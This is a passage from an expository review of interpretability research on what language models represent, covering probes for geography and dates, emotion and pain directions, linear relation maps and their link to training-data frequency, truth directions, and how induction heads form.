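If the model represents geography, rather than the probe learning it, the probe should also work for regions left out of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time. For each place in that country, they measured the share of all names whose predicted locations were closer to the place's true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error was 0.07 when the probe's training data included the country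 and 0.16 when it did not. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, since broader features, such as one for a whole region, could produce the same result. Within New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error to 0.43, close to chance.

Every method failed when Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data. R² was negative for both latitude and longitude, whether the probe used word vectors, article vectors, Pythia or Llama-2. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 153 degrees, slightly worse than GloVe's.

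This test is very demanding, however. Nearly every other inhabited place lies east of the Americas, so a probe trained without them has to predict longitudes beyond any it has seen. The slow waves that Karkada and colleagues described suggest that even a model with a good map built from such waves would fail, because a probe can add them up into a nearly straight line only over the range it was trained on. For example, the sine of x is close to x near zero (the sine of 0.5 is 0.48) but not farther away (the sine of 3 is 0.14).

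Dates allow a fairer test, because one can leave out a period that has training data on both sides. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and left out each in turn. Overall, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for the word vectors and the article vectors. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 for GloVe. The transformers' advantage is small in absolute terms, but here they had some success and the article vectors had none.

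### Pain

Researchers have used similar methods to look for inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) searched for a direction that distinguishes pain from other unpleasant things. They wrote 200 short sentences ending in "I feel:". Half were about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the other half were controls that described fear, anger, bad news, harmless sensations or nothing in particular. For each of 25 open models, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, and removed the main directions in which the controls varied.

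They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, which is 0.5 for guessing at random. On sentences held back from the calculation, the models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz applied the same procedure to averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88, while the best method based on keywords and other surface features got 0.73. Word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense pleasure, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas all 25 language models separated the two.

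In a revised version from October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues credit Barenholtz with the idea of testing word vectors and report nearly the same figures, 0.84 to 0.88. They then examined what the word vectors fail to reproduce, using two kinds of conversation they had written. In the first, the user insults, rejects or manipulates the model; in the second, the user describes their own grief, abuse or physical pain. On average, the first kind scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the second. In four sets of word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

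They also rewrote insults so that the user insulted themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The average score fell from 0.58 to 0.12, although most of the words stayed the same. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant said every line and the user was about to reply, harm to the user scored higher than the assistant's own suffering, by almost as much as before. The results fit a direction that tracks harm to whoever speaks next, rather than to the model in particular, although Tagliabue and colleagues do not regard this as established.

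They conclude that statistical correlations between words cannot account for these properties. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that *averaged static vectors* cannot. Averaging discards word order. Even a table of three-word sequences, which keeps it, distinguishes "you're an idiot" from "I'm an idiot", and a network could have learned from its corpus how people respond to each.

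### Emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They told it not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They interpret each resulting vector as encoding the broad concept of the emotion.

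The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and identified the correct emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent by chance. The word vector for each emotion's name, without training on any stories, identified the correct emotion 28 to 33 per cent of the time.

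A story written without the word "grief" can still mention funerals and tears, so banning the word is a poor control for vocabulary. Barenholtz found the same on Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, where removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. We don't know how much better Claude would do, because the study had no activations from Claude for these stories.

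A different experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues controls for vocabulary much better. They used the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous, and the activity of the emotion vectors changed with it. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot address this test. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model also has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. An average over all the words of a conversation cannot separate the two.

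### Control tasks and unused information

Comparison with word vectors is one of several ways to check a probe. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, which test whether a probe is learning a task itself rather than reading information from the network. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 2. The network cannot have learned labels invented afterwards. If the probe predicts them well for words from its training data in new sentences, it must have memorised them, and its success on the real task may be memorisation too. A trustworthy probe does much better on the real task than on the control task.

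Memorisation of this kind is less of a concern for the places, because the test names were not in the probe's training data. Learning random coordinates for the Caspian Sea would not help it predict random coordinates for Lake Baikal. A probe could therefore pass a control task easily and still be relying on word associations. Comparing it with static vectors addresses that possibility.

Neither check establishes that the network uses what the probe finds. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples, which doesn't mean the pond represents the word. A probe can also decode rough coordinates from GloVe's static word vectors, but GloVe is only a table, with no later computation that could use them. If representing location requires using the information, GloVe does not represent it.

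A network may carry such information for the same reason. It needs a vector for "Marseille" to predict the words that follow, and that vector will resemble those of other French cities because similar words follow them. The vector therefore contains the city's rough position, whether or not any later layer uses it.

### Changing the activations

Static vectors cannot explain the results of interventions on a network. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation follows the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at different values. For each of the three works they tried, changing only the neuron's value could change which decade the model predicted. Setting either of two location-sensitive neurons to zero most harmed predictions such as the word "Europe" after "one of the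 oldest cities in", or the climate class of a tropical town. These experiments are small, but they are evidence that the model uses information about dates and places.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to do this systematically for location in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave it sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and used the probe to adjust the activation at the city's name. Moving the activation towards the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

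Chen and colleagues attribute the tiny gain to a model already close to its limit, and take the large loss as evidence that it uses location. But moving an activation eighty steps away from the right answer could also push it so far from its normal range that any prediction would suffer, and they report no comparison with random changes of the same size for this task. In a more specific experiment, they moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, which they had trained on the model's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan and China, though the changes were too small to alter the answer. Even a complete success would leave the main question open, because naming a city's country requires knowing only which country it belongs to.

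The evidence for emotion is stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to score each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise means that the model would pick an activity about 77 per cent of the time instead of half the time. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand.

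Adding the pain direction to a model has large effects, but the effects of removing it are less clear. Tagliabue and colleagues added it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B and made the model choose between deleting a user's family photos and deleting their spam. It deleted the photos 94 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they added random directions and never when they added nothing. But in another test, they asked the altered model which button was better to press and which was worse, and on 52 per cent of prompts it gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions. The direction may therefore have pushed the model towards the harmful option without making it prefer that option. Removing the direction entirely changed the replies of only one model out of 25, though Tagliabue and colleagues caution that the models showed little distress to begin with, which left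 little for the removal to change.

Steering experiments like these are evidence that a network can use a direction, but they don't settle whether the direction contains more than word associations. A vector that makes "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely would change a model's output even if it encoded only a set of related words, and Barenholtz notes a proposal that emotion directions work this way. The dose experiment and the rewritten insults test what the directions contain.

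### Statistics or a model of the world

Barenholtz argues that successful decoding cannot establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. The evidence supports this. It also undermines the choice Gurnee and Tegmark began with, which treats statistics and geography as alternatives. People write about neighbouring places in similar words, so word counts contain a rough map. Readers can even recover a map of Middle-earth from word counts, though the place does not exist.

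A map in the activations can therefore come from word statistics and still be a map. The important question is whether the network can use positions that the associated words do not suggest. Barenholtz recommends testing items whose location or date conflicts with the words around them. For example, one could tell a model about an invented town a thousand kilometres due south of Madrid. An average of the description's word vectors would point to Spain, because Madrid is the only place name in it. A model that could use its map would instead answer questions about the climate and neighbouring countries based on the town's actual position in North Africa.

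## Facts: how frequency and wording affect what is represented

Many facts depend on finer distinctions than which country a city is in. Both "Paris" and "Lyon" often appear near "France", but only Paris is its capital. To get this right, a network has to connect a *subject* (France) to an *object* (Paris) through a particular *relation* (has as its capital).

### One map for a whole relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that the path from subject to object is sometimes close to a single *affine map*, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector:

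o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final activation, just before the unembedding. The same W and b must work for every country. To find W, the researchers took eight examples such as "The capital of France is", calculated how a small change to each number in s would change each number in o, and averaged the results. The averages underestimate how much o changes, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

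In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and β is 1. W turns (x, y) into (y, 2x), and b is (1, 0). The map sends France, at (1, 2), to (3, 2), which stands for Paris. It sends Italy, at (2, 0), to (1, 4), which stands for Rome.

*Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full network give the same top answer. To measure *causality*, the researchers run the map backwards. To get "Rome" for France, o has to change by (−2, 2), which requires a change of (1, −2) in s. Adding that to France's activation gives (2, 0), the activation for Italy. In a real network, the researchers make the calculated change to s partway through a run and count a success if the network's top answer becomes the new object.

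| Relation in GPT-J | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its superlative | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Country to its capital | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to their sport | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Person to their occupation | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The scores cover only facts that GPT-J gets right, and the list of capitals has 24 countries. Hernandez and colleagues tried 47 relations, and 48 per cent of these had a map that matched the network for most subjects. No linear method exceeded 6 per cent faithfulness for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly.

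A map may fail partly because of how researchers fitted it. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on more examples per relation and could often recover the object's own vector from the subject's activation, where the earlier method had not. A successful map can also be less specific than it seems. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as which country something belongs to, regardless of whether it is a capital city or a dish.

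### Co-occurrence and linear maps

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues investigated why some relations have good maps and others don't. They used two sizes of OLMo, a model whose training text and training order are public, so they could count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by any point in training. For GPT-J, they used counts over whole documents.

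In the OLMo models, a relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects co-occurred. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above these co-occurrence counts:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject–object pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
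| OLMo 7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,447 |

The abstract gives the figures for GPT-J and OLMo 7B the other way round. The thresholds apply to averages over a relation, so they do not imply that a network needs 2,000 mentions of France with Paris to learn that one fact. Relations above the threshold had good maps even early in training, which suggests the number of mentions matters, not just the length of training.

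A network can also answer correctly without a good affine map. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time when given five examples, but the causality score was only 44 per cent. These stars and constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. The network must recall the constellations in a way that a single affine map does not capture.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason why the maps should be linear. It analyses a simplified model in which contexts and next words reflect yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. In this model, if the odds of "female" are the same in every context that leaves gender open, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" must be parallel to that between "man" and "woman", at least within the part of the space that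 those contexts cover.

Real text rarely meets that condition. But Jiang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified loss, that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training) makes the differences parallel even when the condition fails. When the context shows that the person is a woman, the network must push the probability of "king" towards zero. Many vectors would do this equally well, but gradient descent converges on the same direction for every pair of words like "king" and "queen". In this account, the linear format depends on the training procedure as well as on the statistics.

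### Estimating counts from a model

Merullo and colleagues also estimated how often a term occurs in a corpus from measurements of a language model trained on that corpus. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the language model's accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the faithfulness and causality scores of the model's maps.

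For relations not used to fit the forest, its estimate of an object's frequency was within a factor of ten of the truth about 70 per cent of the time. Without the map scores, it did little better than guessing the average. A forest fitted to OLMo also worked on GPT-J, where 65 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten, compared with 42 per cent without the map scores. The method was much less accurate at estimating how often a subject and object occur together, and barely did better than guessing the average on new relations.

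The forest estimated that "Princess Diana" occurs 5,826 times in GPT-J's corpus based on the fact that she is Prince William's mother, but only 131 times based on the same fact about Prince Harry. The true count is 27,094. If the forest were recovering a number that the network stored for Diana, the two estimates should agree. Its inputs include no activations, only measures of how well the model and its maps perform, and performance tends to be better for common terms.

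How often something appears in training text can leave traces in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that frequency, and a probe can pick up those traces. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and found that a linear probe could recover the order in which the model was trained on the new data. A forum post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, suggests a simpler explanation, because its probe could recover the score that a model had just given to the correct token. If the model predicts recent data better, a probe for training order may only be detecting how well the model predicts.

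Merullo and colleagues' results are evidence that co-occurrence affects how a network represents a fact, but not that the network stores the co-occurrence count. Stolfo and colleagues looked for a component that tracks the frequencies of single tokens, but Merullo and colleagues did not look for one that tracks the co-occurrence count.

### The same facts in one wording or several

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained small networks from scratch on the biographies until the networks correctly predicted the first token of each fact more than 99 per cent of the time.

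Next they fine-tuned the networks on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on the other half. The facts were the same in every version of the corpus.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
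| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. A larger network trained on each fixed biography 1,350 times still could not answer the questions.

When a network was trained on one fixed biography per person, a nearly linear probe of its internal states could identify the employer just before the text stated it, but at earlier positions the probe was right only about 2 per cent of the time. After training on five shuffled versions of each biography, the probe was right nearly 100 per cent of the time before the text had stated any of the six facts, so the network had linked the employer to the person's name.

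In the fixed order, the birth date and birth city always come before the employer. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, so the two together identify more than 99 per cent of the people. A network can therefore look up the employer from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" instead of from the name, and predict the training text just as well. In about a sixth of the shuffled biographies, the employer comes first, so the network has only the name to predict it from. As with the networks trained on "tick tock", the fixed text permits two methods that give different answers only on inputs unlike the training data, such as a question that contains only a name.

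Other text in the corpus can change how a network represents a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, and left the original people with one unchanged biography each. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities, accuracy on the original people was 86.8 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent without the celebrities. Probes confirmed that the network linked more of the original people's facts to their names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

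What a model represents also depends on the training task. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a similar network to fill in missing words, using context from both sides. Even with varied biographies, it did well only on birth dates and majors. For the other facts, it seems to have relied on neighbouring words, such as the state that follows a city, instead of the person's name.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, made a similar comparison with models that already knew English. They taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented places, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. One version of the text stated each fact directly in ten wordings. The other stated it indirectly, for instance by assigning a colour to each of several cities and then saying that Andoria's capital has Copperton's colour. This passage also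 mentioned the other cities alongside Andoria, so co-occurrence alone did not reveal the capital.

The model scored perfectly on simple questions after fine-tuning on either version. On questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, it scored 38.8 per cent after the direct text and 92.5 per cent after the indirect text. Zhang and colleagues then reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, a few layers at a time. Answers to the simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers after the direct text, but on the lowest third after the indirect text.

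They interpret this as the difference between learning co-occurrence and learning a true factual association. But the indirect text also has statistical structure, spread over several sentences. It also gives the model practice in combining statements, which could help with two-step questions. The experiment supports the claim that the form of the text affects where a model stores a fact better than it supports the claim that one kind of storage doesn't depend on the text's statistics.

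### True statements near other true statements

Several groups have found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones across many subjects, including arithmetic and geography. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), propose that such directions can form because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that detects falsehood can therefore predict the next claim better.

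Their evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an event is labelled false even when an article accurately reports that it did not take place. The result therefore shows that denials cluster within articles, but not that false statements do.

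Their toy model tests whether such clustering would be enough. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. In a share ρ of the texts, both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In the rest, both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading lowers the network's loss on the last token by

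−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit if half of the texts are true, and 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

The simplest network has one attention layer that averages the tokens so far. Training gives it weights with which "France" adds a component that predicts "Paris" and subtracts a copy of "France", while "Paris" does the reverse. These four pieces roughly cancel in a true text but not after "France, Rome", so the vector in the residual stream is longer there. A normalisation step then divides the vector by its length, which lowers the scores for the next attribute and makes the network less confident. For instance, if the rest of the stream has length 3 and each of the four leftover pieces has length 1, all at right angles, the network divides by 3 after a true statement and by 3.6 after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model normalisation is also what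 allows a linear probe to separate true from false at the first attribute.

When they trained all the weights of a one-layer network on texts of which 99 per cent were true, the network learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even after a false statement. A linear probe could separate true from false texts only from about batch 7,500. At about the same time, the network began giving the memorised attribute less probability after a false statement.

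The data's role depended on the network's design. With attention fixed as a plain average, a truth direction appeared even when every training text was true and there were no false statements to cluster. When the network could learn where to attend, training on only true texts produced no truth direction, because the network learned to ignore the first pair. But a direction appeared when 99.9 per cent of the texts were true. Clustering is therefore enough to produce a truth direction in these networks, but not always necessary.

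Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Adding the truth direction to the activations raised it again. This fits the theory, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not alter Llama's training text and do not expect Llama to use the same mechanism as the toy model.

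### Separating causes by changing the data

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is also the most frequent one. To separate truth from frequency, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the total probability assigned to it and to all the errors the program could have generated. When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it gave 48.8 per cent, slightly below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller networks did not favour the correct solution in either case, but the correct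 solution did get more probability than the errors from one other false rule. Krestnikov measured only outputs, so the results do not show whether these networks had a truth direction. They do show that correct and false answers that appear equally often can get unequal probabilities, depending on how regular the errors are.

The biographies suggest that Merullo and colleagues' thresholds partly measure how varied the text is. In ordinary text, a subject and object that co-occur 2,000 times will usually do so in many different wordings and orders, so a correlation cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. In the fixed biographies, a name and an employer appeared together 1,350 times, more than GPT-J's threshold of 1,097, but the network still could not answer questions about them. The comparison is loose, because answering questions is a different test from fitting a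 map and the networks differ in size. Researchers could test whether variety matters by training networks on biographies that vary the number of repetitions and wordings separately, then fitting an affine map from names to employers in each network.

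## Induction heads: a copying rule learned from repetition in text

Text repeats itself within documents as well as across a corpus. Once a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the next "Mrs" will probably be followed by "Dursley" too, even if the name never occurred in the training text. Transformers learn to make this kind of prediction with a circuit whose main part is an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small two-layer transformers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but not in ordinary one-layer models.

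### Completing "A B … A"

Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. To predict that B comes next, the network has to attend from the second A to the earlier B. But at first these two positions have nothing in common, because one holds the embedding of A and the other holds the embedding of B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the task takes two layers.

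An attention head sets its weights by comparing a *query*, computed from the current position, with a *key* computed from each position it can attend to. The better the match, the larger the weight. The circuit works in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* at B attends to the position just before it and adds a copy of A to B's residual stream. This marks B as having come after A.
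2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A computes its query from A and its keys from these marks. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B into the current position's stream, which raises B's score as the next token.

Take the meaningless text "plum seven crow plum", and suppose that a matching mark scores 5 and everything else scores 0. Softmax then gives these attention weights at the second "plum":

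| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| plum | none (start of text) | 0 | 0.007 |
| seven | came after "plum" | 5 | 0.980 |
| crow | came after "seven" | 0 | 0.007 |
| plum | came after "crow" | 0 | 0.007 |

The head copies "seven", although nothing in the weights connects "seven" with "plum". A skip-trigram table needs a separate entry for each association between two words, whereas this circuit only has to match a token with its earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of their induction heads and found the pattern expected from matching and copying, although they were not sure their summary measure was the best one.

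Some induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2, where an earlier head copies the position of the previous A and the induction head attends to the next position.

### Random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and it raises that token's score. The head's *prefix-matching score* is its average attention weight on that token.

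Corpus counts don't help here, because many of the random pairs never occur in the training text and there are more than 10^117 possible 25-token sequences. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter transformer on ordinary text for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. After 5,000 training steps, it nevertheless correctly predicted the last token of a repeated 25-token sequence 93.7 per cent of the time.

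Interventions link this ability to induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens in artificial sequences no better than chance after researchers set the output of every induction head to zero. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

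Olsson and colleagues tested the two-step explanation by changing the network so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it. This does the previous-token head's job without an extra layer. One-layer transformers with this change became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer transformers don't show.

The rule also produces a predictable mistake. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after its induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because it now predicted "Dursley" again.

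In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified other heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens and also help with translation. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

### Why repetition rewards copying

Bigram counts alone don't determine whether copying is useful. Imagine a corpus in which half of the documents are about a Dr Lee and half about a Dr Shah, and no document mentions both. In a second corpus, a coin toss decides the name after every "Dr". "Lee" follows "Dr" half the time in both, so the bigram counts match. But copying the earlier name cuts the loss on each later mention from 0.69 to almost zero in the first corpus and doesn't reduce it in the second. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) similarly notes that text generated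 only from bigram probabilities often lacks consistent repeats, which prevents an induction head from forming. Adding certain words that always have the same successor within a sequence allows a two-layer transformer to learn one.

Şahin and colleagues measured how often copying would help predict the next token in a real corpus. Of their 41.7 billion training tokens, 31.7 per cent completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. They then trained a second model on the same text but left those tokens out of the loss, so the model still read the repeats but was not trained to predict them. As a control, they trained a third model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out of the loss.

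| Tokens left out of the loss | Correct on repeated random tokens at step 5,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7% |
| Random tokens | 93.5% |
| Tokens that complete a repeated pair | 13.3% |

The model trained without the reward for copying developed fewer and weaker induction heads. It still learned to copy to some extent, perhaps through near-repeats such as "National" with and without a leading space, which are different tokens with similar embeddings. Copying decreased further when the loss also excluded near-repeats.

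Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, selected chunks of web text to control what share of them contained a repeated bigram. Larger shares led to higher prefix-matching scores, and no induction heads formed when the share was only 30 per cent. None formed when the model read 16 or fewer tokens at a time either, probably because such short stretches contain few repeats. The relevant statistic therefore depends on both the corpus and how developers divide it into contexts.

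The share of chunks with repeats had no significant effect on when the heads began to form. Aoyama and colleagues could predict the timing from the number of contexts per training step, B, and the length of each context in tokens, C:

steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 contexts of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 steps. The size of the model made no significant difference.

### Learning from the context or storing in the weights

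A network can use information in its current input, which researchers call *in-context learning*, or information that training has stored in its weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which kinds of training data favour each. They used images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the transformer had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training.

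Some sequences were *bursty*, meaning that the character in the last image had already appeared three times. The network could then get the right answer either by copying the label from the context or by recalling it from earlier training. Chan and colleagues tested the two abilities separately afterwards. To test in-context learning, they used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so only the context could help. To test memory, they used familiar characters that didn't appear earlier in the sequence.

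Networks learned more in context and memorised less when the training data had a larger share of bursty sequences, or when it had more distinct characters and the network saw each one less often. At first, no network was good at both in-context learning and memorisation. Some relied on the context early on, then more on their weights as training repeated the same characters.

Natural language is also *skewed*, with a few very common words and many rare ones. Chan and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the character at rank k proportional to 1/k^α. With α at zero, all 12,800 characters were equally common, and the network learned only from context. With a high α, it memorised the common characters and lost the ability to learn from context. With α at 1, roughly the value for natural languages, it both memorised common characters and learned from context. The ten most common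 characters then make up about 29 per cent of the data, so memorising them is useful, but using the context still helps with the thousands of rare ones.

Whether a network learned from context depended on its architecture as well as its training data. Recurrent networks, an older design that carries forward a running summary of earlier inputs, never learned from context in these experiments, although they had as many layers and parameters as the transformer and were trained on the same sequences.

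The two strategies also coexist in networks trained on text, but in different heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer during training (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2025). The network learned bigrams and then longer n-grams, as is usual, before developing previous-token heads and then induction heads. By the end, it had two induction heads and many heads that memorised common token sequences.

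Wang and colleagues also estimated how much information it takes to specify each head's weights, using a local version of the complexity measure λ from singular learning theory. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences had higher values, and the induction heads had low ones. The exact values are uncertain, but Wang and colleagues have reason to trust their order, which is what one would expect if an induction head contains a short rule and the memorising heads contain long lists.

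### Which training texts build the head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Jianhui Chen, Yuzhang Luo and Liangming Pan (2026) looked for the training passages that contribute most to an induction head. They studied four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, focusing on the period of training when the heads form.

Retraining a model without each passage in turn would take far too long, so they estimated each passage's effect with an *influence function*:

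influence = −p · H⁻¹c

Here c describes how a small increase in each of the head's weights would change its copying of repeated random tokens, and p describes how the same increase would change the loss on the passage. The matrix H corrects for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Suppose the head has two weights, H makes no difference, and c is (2, 1). A passage with p = (−0.3, −0.1) has an influence of 0.7, because training on it raises both weights, which improves copying. A passage with p = (0.2, −0.1) has an influence of −0.3.

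The formula is an approximation, so the researchers tested it by retraining the models. For the smallest model, they ranked about a million passages and selected the top 100,000. Preventing the selected passages from changing the weights delayed or weakened the induction heads, while doing the same with random passages had almost no effect. Extra copies of the selected passages made the heads form sooner, but extra copies of random passages did not.

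The selected passages speed up the circuit's development, but most of the corpus also supports it. The paper calls these passages necessary, which is a stronger claim than its results support. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without them. Heads even began to form when the researchers blocked a random 95 per cent of all passages during the critical period.

Many of the top passages were highly repetitive. They included XML files, mathematical typesetting code (LaTeX), other computer code, database rows, and nonsense such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. One XML file listed the colours of a computer terminal, and each entry began with the same long string of characters. The researchers identified these types by reading top-ranked passages. They did not remove all LaTeX or XML from the corpus, so they have not measured how much each format contributes.

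A further experiment tested the importance of repetitive structure. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the top 2,000 passages and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the induction heads' scores by 10 to 16 per cent across the four models, compared with training without it. Passages with the same repeated bigrams and trigrams as the selected ones, and from similar sources, had a smaller effect, so the amount of repetition doesn't fully explain the result. The distance between repeats might also matter, but the study does not isolate a cause.

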